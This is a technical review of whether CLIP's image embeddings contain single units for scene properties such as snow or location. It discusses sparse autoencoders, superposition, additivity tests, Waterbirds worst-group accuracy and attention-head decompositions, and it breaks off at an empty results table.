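# Monosemantic neurons for background and scene properties in CLIP image representations

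## CLIP, sparse autoencoders and what a scene neuron would be

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Training puts the embedding of an image close to the embedding of a caption that fits it. Developers use the image network to process visual input in larger systems, including chat models that answer questions about pictures.

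An image embedding mixes information about the main object and its surroundings in a few hundred numbers. Interpretability researchers try to separate such vectors into units that each represent one thing. A scene neuron would be a unit that represents one property of the surroundings, such as snow, water, a kitchen or night, whether the main object is a dog or a bus. It is hard to establish that CLIP contains such units because most tests of single units have used objects, or backgrounds that tend to appear with particular objects.

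### From picture to vector

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (N was 32,768) and compares every image with every text. The measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two embeddings divided by their lengths:

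sim(I, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

Here v is the embedding of image I, and t stands for both the text and its embedding. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones.

CLIP's training uses no labels such as "dog" or "snow", but any detail that helps to tell the right caption from 32,767 wrong ones lowers the loss, and the setting is often such a detail. If a batch contains several photographs of huskies, the caption "husky in snow" may fit only one of them. Radford's team lists geo-localization, working out where a photograph was taken, among the tasks that CLIP learned during training. On SUN, a benchmark of scene categories, CLIP more than doubled the accuracy of the earlier system that the team compared it with. The embedding therefore contains information about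 surroundings, but these results don't show whether separate units encode it.

CLIP can classify images without further training, known as zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and picks the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. Later sections use this procedure to test whether removing a unit changes the predicted class.

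Most of the work on units uses image encoders that are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and turns each one into a vector called a patch token. The largest CLIP model of 2021, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, uses 14-pixel squares, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens. An extra vector, the CLS token, starts with no image content. In every layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network, the MLP, processes each token separately. Attention and the MLP both add their results to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear projection turns the CLS token into the image's embedding.

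Because attention mixes information across tokens, a patch token in a late layer does not necessarily describe the image patch at its position. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) describes earlier findings that some patch tokens in plain background areas lose their local detail and hold information about the whole image instead. A unit that is active on a patch of empty sky may therefore be unrelated to sky.

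### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The simplest place to look for a unit that responds to snow is among CLIP's own neurons. A raw neuron is one coordinate of one layer, and its activation on a given token is a single number. Researchers sort a large image collection by this number and inspect the top images. The neuron is monosemantic if these images share one concept and polysemantic if they show several unrelated ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows polysemantic CLIP neurons that respond to objects ranging from cellphones to rulers.

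The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store many more features (properties of the input) than it has coordinates, if each feature gets its own direction and the network tolerates some interference. This helps only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. There are then too few neurons for each feature to have its own, so some neurons must respond to several features.

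In one of the 2022 toy models, five features had to share two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Snow and kitchens look like good candidates for this kind of packing because most photographs contain neither. Daylight is a worse candidate because it is present in so many.

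Part of the field turned against this account in late 2026, at least for the hidden neurons of MLPs and similar layers. Cammarata (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, October 2026) re-examined InceptionV1, the image classifier behind the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons, and attributed its messy late layers to architectural faults and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. But InceptionV1 learns object classes, so the result may not carry over to scene settings in CLIP. Two months earlier, Turner, Wu and Batson (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, August 2026) had still taken polysemantic neurons as their starting point.

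The two camps may disagree less about CLIP than it seems. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but none in the MLP neurons. Much of the work on finding units in CLIP uses the residual stream or the final embedding, where individual coordinates have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply any invertible transformation to such a space, undo it in the next set of weights, and have an identical model with different coordinates. A search for scene neurons in the residual stream therefore needs some other way of choosing directions, even if Cammarata is right about MLPs.

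### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for this. It is a small network that researchers train on vectors from a finished CLIP model, which they leave unchanged. Given a CLIP vector v, it computes

z = ReLU(E(v − b))

v̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E produces one number for each latent, as the SAE's units are known, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result z is the list of activations. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction of one latent, so the reconstruction v̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a shared offset b. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, fix every direction at length one, which stops the SAE from shrinking its activations and stretching its directions to compensate. Training minimises

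loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the activations times a constant λ. A larger λ means fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations.

An SAE usually has many more latents than its input has coordinates. With 64 latents per coordinate, an SAE for the 768-coordinate residual stream of ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP model, has 49,152 latents. Sparsity varies between SAEs. Ro and colleagues allow an average of 30 active latents per token, while Joseph and colleagues counted 300 to 700 on patch tokens.

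A toy case shows the mechanism. Suppose that CLIP's vectors had two coordinates and the dictionary had four latents, with these directions:

- snow (1, 0)
- kitchen (−1, 0)
- dog (0, 1)
- bus (0, −1)

If b is zero and the encoder uses the same directions, a latent's activation is the dot product of its direction with v, or zero if that is negative. An empty snowfield might have v = (2, 0). The dot products are 2, −2, 0 and 0, so only the snow latent is active, and 2 × (1, 0) reconstructs v exactly. For a dog in snow, v = (2, 1) and the dot products are 2, −2, 1 and −1. The snow latent has activation 2 and the dog latent has activation 1, which gives 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1).

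The snow latent has the same activation with or without the dog, as a scene neuron should. The first raw coordinate is polysemantic because it is positive for snow and negative for kitchens. The scheme fails when snow and a kitchen appear together. For example, snow at 2 plus kitchen at 1 gives (1, 0), which the SAE decodes as weak snow and no kitchen.

By the same arithmetic, the loss can favour a latent that combines object and scene. Suppose nearly all the dogs in the training images are huskies in snow, at (2, 1), and the autoencoder has a fifth latent with direction (2, 1)/√5. That latent can rebuild the vector perfectly on its own with an activation of about 2.24, while the snow and dog latents need activations that sum to 3. The single latent has the smaller penalty, so if the encoder can keep the other two off, the loss favours one "husky in snow" latent over two that would be useful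 elsewhere. By the triangle inequality, this holds for any two directions that are not parallel. The loss does not reward a latent for keeping its meaning when the object changes.

The method also assumes that a direction has one meaning at every strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. If CLIP had directions like that, the images that activate a latent most strongly would be a poor guide to what its weaker activations mean.

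### Five meanings of "background"

Suppose that an SAE does yield a tidy latent and someone labels it "background". The word covers at least five things:

- the region outside the object, meaning every pixel that a mask of the object leaves over
- the kind of place, such as a kitchen, a forest or a street
- a condition that can hold in many places, such as snow, fog or night
- a geographic location
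- a photographic backdrop, such as the white sheet behind a pair of shoes in a catalogue

A unit can be monosemantic for one of these and useless for another. Snow falls on streets and in forests, so a unit that responds perfectly to snow is a poor guide to the kind of place. A kitchen unit may depend on stoves and refrigerators. It would then respond to the main object in a photograph of a refrigerator, so by the pixel definition it would not be a background unit. A unit for Tokyo could draw on shop signs, taxis and overhead wires, which share a location but look nothing alike. A unit for plain white surroundings might be active for catalogue photos of shoes, overcast skies and snowfields, so it would describe the region consistently but mix three kinds of scene.

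Objects beside the main object are a further complication, because a cow next to a car lies outside the car's mask but is not a place. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) tests classifiers on the UrbanCars dataset, which treats background and accompanying object as separate attributes, each correlated with the type of car.

How coarsely to define a concept is partly a choice, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note for language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. A unit that is active for both ski slopes and frosted windows can be described as a monosemantic winter unit or an imprecise snow unit. The spatial extent of a concept can also be ambiguous. Ro and colleagues give the example of a "dog" latent that might reflect the whole animal or only the texture of its fur. A "snow" latent could similarly reflect a wintry landscape or just white, grainy patches.

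### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary photographs make it difficult to separate a setting from the objects that belong in it. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) got around this by using the pixel masks in a collection of bird photographs to cut out each bird and paste it onto a scene from the Places dataset. Water scenes came from the categories ocean and natural lake, and land scenes came from bamboo forest and broadleaf forest. They classed seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds.

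In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The validation and test sets split each type evenly between the two backgrounds. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives the sizes as 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images. Only 56 of the training images show a waterbird on land.

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images. The rare combinations of bird and background hardly affect average accuracy, because it weights each group by its share of the training set. Researchers therefore compute accuracy separately for the four combinations and report the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, in the usual way and got 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group.

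Worst-group accuracy is sensitive to training details. In the same experiments, it fell to 21.3% with stronger regularisation and to 6.7% with early stopping. Chakraborty and colleagues list 76.8% for their ordinary baseline. An improvement from removing a scene latent therefore means little without the same model's starting accuracy.

The dataset is useful for studying scene neurons because similar birds appear against both land and water backgrounds. But every object is a bird and the scenes come from only four categories, so a latent that separates water from land could be tracking open horizons or the absence of trees. Some of the scenes also show both land and water.

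### Three conditions for a scene neuron

Let a(o, s) be a unit's activation on an image of object o in setting s. A snow neuron must meet three conditions, and a unit can meet any two without meeting the third.

A scene neuron must respond to one scene property, so that its activation a(o, s) is high for snow, for example, and close to zero for other settings. Most of the published evidence concerns this requirement. Joseph and colleagues show the images that most strongly activate some of their latents. Each of these latents favors either land or water backgrounds, while the raw neurons look mixed. These images do not show how a latent behaves at weaker activations or with other objects.

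The response must also be object-invariant, meaning that it is about the same for any object in the same setting: a(husky, snow) ≈ a(bus, snow) ≈ a(mailbox, snow). Object invariance is a concrete case of what Elhage and colleagues call decomposability, where a feature's meaning does not depend on the values of other features. A husky-in-snow unit fails this test, but it looks exactly like a snow unit if every snow image in the collection contains a husky. Distinguishing the two requires images that pair different objects with different settings.

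Finally, CLIP has to use the unit, meaning that switching the unit off changes CLIP's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, similarly distinguish between what makes a neuron in a language model fire and what the neuron contributes to the output. For a latent of CLIP's final embedding, the effect is easy to calculate. Zero-shot classification between two labels, with text embeddings t₁ and t₂ of length one, depends on the sign of v · (t₁ − t₂). Removing a latent with activation z and direction d changes this product by −z d · (t₁ − t₂). If d is perpendicular to t₁ − t₂, nothing changes, however faithfully the latent tracks snow. So the same latent might matter for "husky" against "wolf" but not for "bus" against "tram". For units in earlier layers, researchers have to run the rest of the network to measure the effect, because every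 later layer transforms the change.

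## How object and background combine in one CLIP embedding

A unit for snow could easily keep its meaning across objects if CLIP built each embedding by adding a vector for the object to a vector for the background. Write f(o, s) for the embedding of object o in setting s. In the simplest case,

f(o, s) = u(o) + b(s)

The embeddings of a photograph of a husky in snow and one of a bus in snow would then contain the same term b(snow). A sparse autoencoder could store this term once and use it for both.

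Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, list four conditions that together are sufficient for this sort of decomposition. Each image must contain only a few concepts, CLIP must encode those concepts while ignoring things like camera orientation, the embedding must be a linear function of the concepts, and the image and text encoders must agree. The last condition matters because their dictionary consists of words. They consider linearity the most critical condition and do not claim that any of the four holds exactly.

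One test of linearity used a blank canvas with two pictures in opposite corners. It compared the canvas's embedding with the best-fitting weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings. For ImageNet photographs, the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, and the sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the canvas's embedding. The two pictures therefore contributed about equally, but the sum missed a good deal of the canvas's embedding. The result also may not apply to an object in front of a scene, because the pictures in this test were side by side.

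CLIP's architecture gives another reason to expect rough additivity. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) writes the image embedding as a sum of what attention adds to the CLS token from each patch, plus contributions from the MLPs and the token's starting value. Replacing the attention terms with their averages over a batch reduced ImageNet accuracy to below 0.1%, while doing the same to the other terms lowered it by only about 1%. So most of what CLIP uses for classification is a sum over patches, and many patches show background. But patch tokens in late layers also hold information from elsewhere in the image, so the sum over background patches does not isolate b(s).

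### Zaazou and Thomas's additivity score

The largest direct test comes from Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*. They cut objects out of MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with object outlines, and pasted them onto random scenes from Places365. This gave them 300,000 composites. For each one they computed three embeddings of length one: v_a for the object image, v_b for the background image and v_ab for the composite. The additivity score is the cosine similarity between the composite and the sum of its parts:

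S = v_ab · (v_a + v_b) / ‖v_a + v_b‖

A score of 1 means the composite points in exactly the same direction as the sum. CLIP averaged 0.82 with the ViT-B/16 transformer and 0.81 with the larger ViT-L/14. SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model from Google with a different training loss, scored 0.91 and 0.90 at the same two sizes. DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, scored 0.66 and 0.64. Transformers trained to classify ImageNet photographs scored between 0.72 and 0.75.

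Zaazou and Thomas conclude that image-text models represent a scene as a nearly linear superposition of foreground and background. They suggest this explains why such models use backgrounds as shortcuts.

These composites are probably a favourable case for additivity, which could be lower in ordinary photographs. A pasted husky has no snow on its fur and casts no shadow, and random pairing mostly produces combinations that were rare in CLIP's training data.

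### How high S is when nothing is additive

There is a bigger problem with the score. CLIP's image embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, so any two of them have a fairly high cosine similarity. Suppose that the composite had nothing in common with its parts beyond this, and that every pair of embeddings had cosine c. Then v_ab · (v_a + v_b) is 2c and the length of v_a + v_b is √(2 + 2c), which gives

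S = √2 · c / √(1 + c)

This floor is 0.58 at c = 0.5 and 0.76 at c = 0.7.

The right value of c depends on the model and the images. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports an average of 0.52 for CLIP ViT-B/32 on Mini-ImageNet, a small set of natural photographs, which puts the floor at 0.60. For DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, the average is 0.07 and the floor is only 0.10. If the weights in the canvas experiment of Bhalla and colleagues are a least-squares fit to unit-length embeddings, their ImageNet figures imply a lower c for CLIP, about 0.34, and a floor of 0.42. Their CLIP model was trained on different data, which may explain some of the gap.

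There is less evidence for SigLIP 2. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* describes SigLIP 2's image embeddings as clustering in a separate region, so c should be above zero. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports an average similarity of 55.9% for SigLIP 2, but its images were 73 screenshots of small-business websites. If c were 0.56, the floor would be 0.63.

Zaazou and Thomas do not control for this in their image experiment. They mention that natural images occupy a narrow cone of the embedding space, but they report neither the average cosine between their object and background images nor the score for mismatched composites. They do report the matching cosine for text. There they compared prompts such as "a photo of a bird, swamp" with the sum of the two one-word prompts, for 5,000 word pairs. The floor in this table follows from their cosines by the formula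 above:

| Text encoder | Cosine between the two separate prompts | Floor | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Word2Vec, an older system that gives every word a fixed vector, is additive. The large SigLIP 2 text encoder is only 0.05 above its floor, a smaller margin than that of BERT, the language model that Zaazou and Thomas present as the non-additive contrast. CLIP's text encoders are further above their floors.

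CLIP's image scores are also well above any plausible floor, so the composites do resemble their parts. But a composite could score this high by resembling only one part. If an encoder ignored the background entirely, v_ab would equal v_a and S would be √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.82 at c = 0.34 and 0.87 at c = 0.52. CLIP's actual score is 0.82, so an average of S cannot establish that CLIP adds a background vector to an object vector.

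The comparison with DINOv2 is shaky too. One can estimate what S would be after subtracting the shared direction, if all three embeddings contain it to the same degree and unrelated images have nothing else in common:

S′ = (S · √(2 + 2c) − 2c) / (√2 · (1 − c))

For CLIP ViT-B/16, this gives about 0.57 with c = 0.52 and 0.71 with c = 0.34. DINOv2 would have about 0.63 if its c is as low as DINOv3's. These figures are rough because the c values come from other models and other photographs, but they suggest that either model could have the higher value. CLIP's lead in the published scores may come from its narrower cone of embeddings.

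Other evidence shows that CLIP encodes the background. In a two-dimensional map of bird composites, Zaazou and Thomas found that CLIP's embeddings grouped first by background and then by type of bird. CLIP also tends to detect trains where there are only railway tracks, according to *Concept Regions Matter* (2025). It is still uncertain whether a given background contributes the same vector each time.

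Additivity makes a precise prediction about this:

f(husky, snow) − f(husky, street) = f(bus, snow) − f(bus, street)

Zaazou and Thomas put the same birds on land and on water, and divided the distance between the two average embeddings by the spread within the two sets. They calculated this ratio separately for landbirds and waterbirds, and the average was 30.4 for CLIP, so changing the background moves the embedding a long way relative to that spread. But the ratio measures only the length of the shift. If the shifts for landbirds and waterbirds pointed the same way, that would be much better evidence for a reusable water direction.

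### Averaging the background away

Zaazou and Thomas use additivity to build a vector for an object without its surroundings. They paste one object onto K random backgrounds, average the K embeddings and rescale the result to length one. Before rescaling, the average should be approximately

u(o) + (1/K) Σ b(s_k)

As K grows, the second term approaches the mean of all background vectors. This nonzero mean is the same for every object, so it does not help tell objects apart. The term's variance around the mean is proportional to 1/K, so with ten backgrounds, a tenth of the original variance remains.

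They confirmed the 1/K decay for up to 40 backgrounds, using the mean of 100,000 background images as the reference, but they measured it only on images of backgrounds without objects. The average of K independent samples shows this decay for any encoder, additive or not, so the curve is not evidence about how CLIP combines objects with scenes.

Their measurements on composites are more informative. As K increased, the averaged vector became more similar to the object's text embedding and less similar to the closest of 30 background categories. But this would happen even without strict additivity. If CLIP gave a husky in snow an extra component that neither huskies nor snow have on their own, averaging over many settings would dilute that component too.

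The same method should also give a candidate vector for a background, by averaging the embeddings of many different objects against that background and subtracting the overall mean. One could then check how closely a snow latent's direction matches the vector for snowy backgrounds.

### What the Waterbirds result owes to additivity

Zaazou and Thomas use the averaged vectors in a method they call Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP). They place each of about 5,000 cut-out birds on ten backgrounds, embed the images with a frozen copy of the encoder, and average the ten vectors to get that bird's anchor. They then retrain the encoder to map each bird to its anchor whatever the background. The loss is one minus the cosine similarity to the anchor.

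Without training on Waterbirds, ordinary CLIP has a worst-group accuracy of 51.3%, and BAP raises it to 72.1%. The figure of more than 90% comes from also training a linear classifier on the encoder's embeddings of Waterbirds images. In the hardest version, where every training waterbird is on water and every landbird on land, this classifier scores 24.5% with ordinary CLIP and 91.8% with BAP. A control that used the same composites but ordinary classification training reached 71.4%.

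On this dataset, the gain depends surprisingly little on the anchors. With K = 1 there is no averaging and the anchor still contains one random background, yet worst-group accuracy was already 87.1%. It rose to 92.1% with 16 backgrounds. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced all the anchors with two random perpendicular vectors, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds, it was 90.2%. Most of the gain must therefore come from forcing many backgrounds onto one target. But the random targets failed badly on natural photographs of other bird pairs, with worst-group accuracies of 11.7% and 7.1%, so the anchors help to preserve CLIP's information about objects.

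BAP also damaged scene recognition. Zero-shot accuracy on photographs of oceans fell from 81% to 1%, and on classrooms from 93% to 0%. Accuracy on igloos fell only from 93% to 81%, perhaps because an igloo is itself an object. Unlike removing latents from an unchanged CLIP, BAP changes the encoder's weights, so its success does not mean that the original CLIP had a background term that one could subtract.

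### Sums of objects and what they leave out

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) provided a better measure of additivity in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, a study of how CLIP represents which colour belongs to which shape. They estimated a vector for each object, such as a red cube, by averaging the embeddings of all the rendered two-object scenes that contain it. They then tried to reconstruct each scene's embedding as the sum of its two object vectors.

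Their measure is R², the share of the variation between scenes that the sum accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ‖f − u₁ − u₂‖² / Σ‖f − f̄‖²

Here f is a scene's embedding, u₁ and u₂ are the vectors of its objects, and f̄ is the average embedding of all scenes. A direction that all images share raises S but not R², because R² is measured relative to the average. R² was 0.90 for text descriptions, 0.75 for images of coloured animals, and 0.78 for scenes of simple geometric solids. With separate vectors for each object's position, it was 0.92, 0.84, and 0.83, respectively.

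As a baseline, an image encoder with random weights reached 0.47 and 0.53 on the animal scenes, probably because the two animals occupy different parts of the picture. Even crude pixel features of the whole scene are then close to the sum of the features of each animal. An object and its background also occupy different parts of the picture, so the same effect could occur with them.

Uselis and colleagues also edited scenes by subtracting the vector of one object and adding that of another, then checked whether the nearest real embedding belonged to the intended scene. For CLIP ViT-B/32 on the geometric scenes, this always worked if the two original objects differed in both colour and shape. If they shared a colour or a shape, the success rate dropped to 38%, and to 10% with ViT-L/14. This is probably because two red objects, for example, overlap in CLIP's space, so it is hard to remove one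 without disturbing the other. A polar bear on snow could cause the same difficulty, since both are white.

None of these experiments varied the background, so anything they suggest about scene properties is an inference. For the animal scenes, 16 to 25% of the image embeddings is unexplained. Part of this is due to position, since the explained share is higher with separate position vectors, and part may be due to interaction, meaning a component that depends on the particular combination rather than on either part alone.

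There is evidence that CLIP's embeddings contain information about combinations that can't be predicted from their parts. Uselis and colleagues subtracted the average vectors for each single colour and animal, and trained linear classifiers on what was left. The classifiers could hardly identify colours or animals separately (accuracy fell from 94% to 5%), but they still identified the colour-animal combinations 85% of the time. The random encoder showed a similar pattern at a lower level, so training is not the only source of such information. If objects and settings behave the same way, CLIP could represent "husky in snow" partly through a component that can't be predicted from "husky" and "snow" separately. An SAE could then give that component its own latent, which would be a conjunction unit.

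### Interactions grow where objects and scenes go together

Peng and colleagues treat backgrounds explicitly and include such a component in their equation:

f(o, s) = e(o) + e(s) + r(o, s) + η

CLIP's embedding of an image can be written as the sum of an object effect, a setting effect, their interaction r and a remainder η. The gradient of CLIP's training loss has been used to argue that r grows for objects and settings that often appear together in training. It would then be large for a husky in snow and small for a mailbox in a canyon.

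This argument is theoretical, and their evidence for it is indirect. CLIP's accuracy gap between men and women pictured next to an object follows how often each gender appears with that object. But if the argument is right, random composites are a poor guide to natural photographs. Zaazou and Thomas mostly tested pairs for which the interaction should be small. Additivity should be weakest in the cases where a snow unit is hardest to tell from a husky-in-snow unit.

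Even estimating the terms is hard with natural photographs. Peng and colleagues define e(o) as the average embedding of images that contain the object. If nearly all husky photographs show snow, the husky average also encodes snow, and subtracting that average removes part of the scene.

### From a background vector to single units

Suppose that additivity held exactly. A scene neuron would still not follow. Before the ReLU, and leaving aside the offset, a latent with encoder weights w has the value

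w · f(o, s) = w · u(o) + w · b(s)

Swapping a street for snow changes this value by the same amount for every object, but the value can still differ between objects because of the first term. Suppose snow contributes 2 and a street 0, while a husky contributes 0.5 and a mailbox −0.5. In snow, the latent's activation is 2.5 for the husky and 1.5 for the mailbox. On the street, it is 0.5 for the husky and 0 for the mailbox, where the sum is negative. The latent is therefore weakly active for a husky on a street, even though the object and background contributions are additive. Besides additivity, object invariance requires w to be nearly perpendicular to the object vectors.

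According to Peng and colleagues, when an object and a setting often appear together in CLIP's training data, their interaction increases, and so does the similarity between the setting's image vector and the object's text vector. The image vector for snow would then point partly towards the text vector for "husky". An encoder could therefore mistake another animal in snow for a husky even without any interaction.

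Additivity also doesn't determine how the background part divides into properties. The background vectors could fill a subspace of, say, 50 dimensions, and every choice of axes for it would give the same sums. One set of axes might have separate directions for snow and night, while another might have a direction for bright open places, such as snowfields and beaches. Training an SAE favors axes that give sparse activations, and which axes do so depends on which settings occur together in the training images.

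Snow may not have a separate vector. Zaazou and Thomas's test counts each Places365 photograph as one background, so a snowy street at night has a single vector b(s), which need not be the sum of separate vectors for snow, streets and night. In the object study, treating each object as a whole explained 84% of the variation between the animal images, while splitting it into colour and species explained 71%, with position taken into account in both cases. None of these studies ran the equivalent comparison for backgrounds, with snow and darkness varied independently behind the same set of objects.

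## Attention heads and raw neurons in CLIP that respond to scenes

An SAE learns its own axes for the background part of an embedding, whereas early interpretability work looked for scene properties in CLIP's existing attention heads and neurons. Researchers found heads that specialise in places and neurons that respond to seasons and weather. But each of these heads covers many settings, and the neurons often respond to objects too.

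### Splitting the embedding into attention heads

Peng and colleagues write the embedding as a sum of attention terms, MLP terms and a starting value. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) had used the same sum in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* and split its attention terms by head. CLIP normalises the vector before projecting it. For any one image, this is a rescaling and a shift, which they fold into the terms.

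Attention in each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head has its own matrix W and its own weights over the tokens. The direct contribution of one head is

c = Σ α_i P W z_i

where P is the final projection, z_i is the vector of token i and α_i is the weight that the head gives it. The result is a vector in the space that images and texts share, so one can compare it with the embedding of a caption.

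Their models came from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. As in the ablations by Peng and colleagues, replacing the MLP terms with their averages lowered ViT-L/14's ImageNet accuracy by only about one point. Doing the same to the attention terms of all but the last four layers also made little difference. Those four layers have 64 heads in total.

### Fitting descriptions to a head

Their algorithm, TextSpan, labels a head with captions. It starts from the head's contributions to many images and a pool of 3,498 general descriptions that ChatGPT wrote. It then repeats these steps:

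1. Take the dot product of every description's embedding with the head's contribution to every image.
2. Pick the description whose dot product varies most between images.
3. Remove that direction from the contributions and from all the remaining descriptions.

With 60 descriptions per head, they replaced each of the 64 head contributions with its projection onto the descriptions and everything else with its average. Accuracy was 72.77%, close to the original 75.25%. This is only limited evidence for the labels, because a head in ViT-L computes only 64 numbers per token before it writes to the residual stream, so 60 directions nearly fill the available space. The comparison with other sets of directions is stronger evidence, since ChatGPT's descriptions gave higher accuracy than both common English words and random vectors at every set size they tried, starting from ten.

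TextSpan labels a head with the descriptions along which its output varies most, so it can choose a description because the output points away from it on many images. After the first round, each label represents only the part of its embedding that earlier labels do not cover.

Several heads have top descriptions that concern the surroundings:

| Head in ViT-L/14 | Common theme | Examples from the top five descriptions |
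|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 2 | Kind of place | Urban park, home interior, subway station |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geographic location | Arizona desert, Cyprus, Seoul |
| Layer 22, head 7 | Season | Winter landscape, spring blossom, autumn leaves |
| Layer 22, head 12 | Landscape and time of day | Namib Desert, ocean sunset, city at night |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | Charcoal gray, red, minimalist white backdrop |

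CLIP separates some meanings of "background", at least roughly. Kinds of place, geographic locations and seasons each dominate a separate attention head, while the plain photographic backdrop appears in a head for colours.

Other heads have mixed top descriptions. Those for head 12 in layer 20 include grainy film, a beach sunset and the numbers 5 and 10. Properties also recur across heads. One description of a winter landscape ranks first for the season head and also appears for head 15 in layer 21, alongside underwater scenes and scribbles. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many heads lack a clear role. They suggest that some heads may have no coherent property, that the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, or that several heads may have a clear role only in combination.

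### Removing the location heads

To test whether the labels were useful, they turned to Waterbirds, where land and water backgrounds mislead classifiers. They read the descriptions, marked by hand every head that seemed to handle geographic location or the kind of place, and replaced the direct contributions of those heads with their averages. They did not retrain anything. The zero-shot accuracies in percent, before and after, were:

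| OpenCLIP model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 96.1 → 94.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 94.8 → 94.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 25.2 points for ViT-L but by only 6.1 for ViT-H. Accuracy rose a lot for birds on the "wrong" background and fell slightly for waterbirds on water, which is roughly what one would expect from weaker background evidence.

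About half of the background's effect on ViT-L remains after the intervention. ViT-L was 47.1 points better at classifying landbirds on land than landbirds on water, and the intervention reduced that gap to 22.0 points. The gap for waterbirds fell from 26.9 to 14.3 points. The remaining effect is either in heads without a location label or in directions that also describe birds.

Ablating random heads can also improve worst-group accuracy. The control was to ablate ten random heads, repeat this five times and keep the best result. This raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L from 47.7% to 57.7%, which is two fifths of the gain from ablating the location heads. For ViT-B, the control produced more than half of the corresponding gain, and for ViT-H it produced no improvement. Taking the best of five draws favors the control, and a random draw can include location heads by chance. Still, the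 gain from ablating the location heads in ViT-B is only weak evidence that the labels identified the right heads.

### Components for "location" but not for "bird"

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, replaced the hand labelling with a score and extended the method to models without a text encoder. For those models, they trained linear maps that take each component's contribution into CLIP's space. The maps are close to rotations so that they don't change which properties dominate a component.

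The method describes a property with a few example words, which for location are sea, beach, forest, desert, city, sky and marsh. It projects both the component's contribution and the whole embedding onto the directions of these words, and the component's score is the correlation between the two projections across images. A high-scoring component therefore varies with what the full embedding encodes about location.

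For Waterbirds, they picked the ten components in each model that were most associated with location relative to "bird", and set them to their average values. They also rebuilt the dataset without background photographs that already contained birds. The accuracies in percent were:

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
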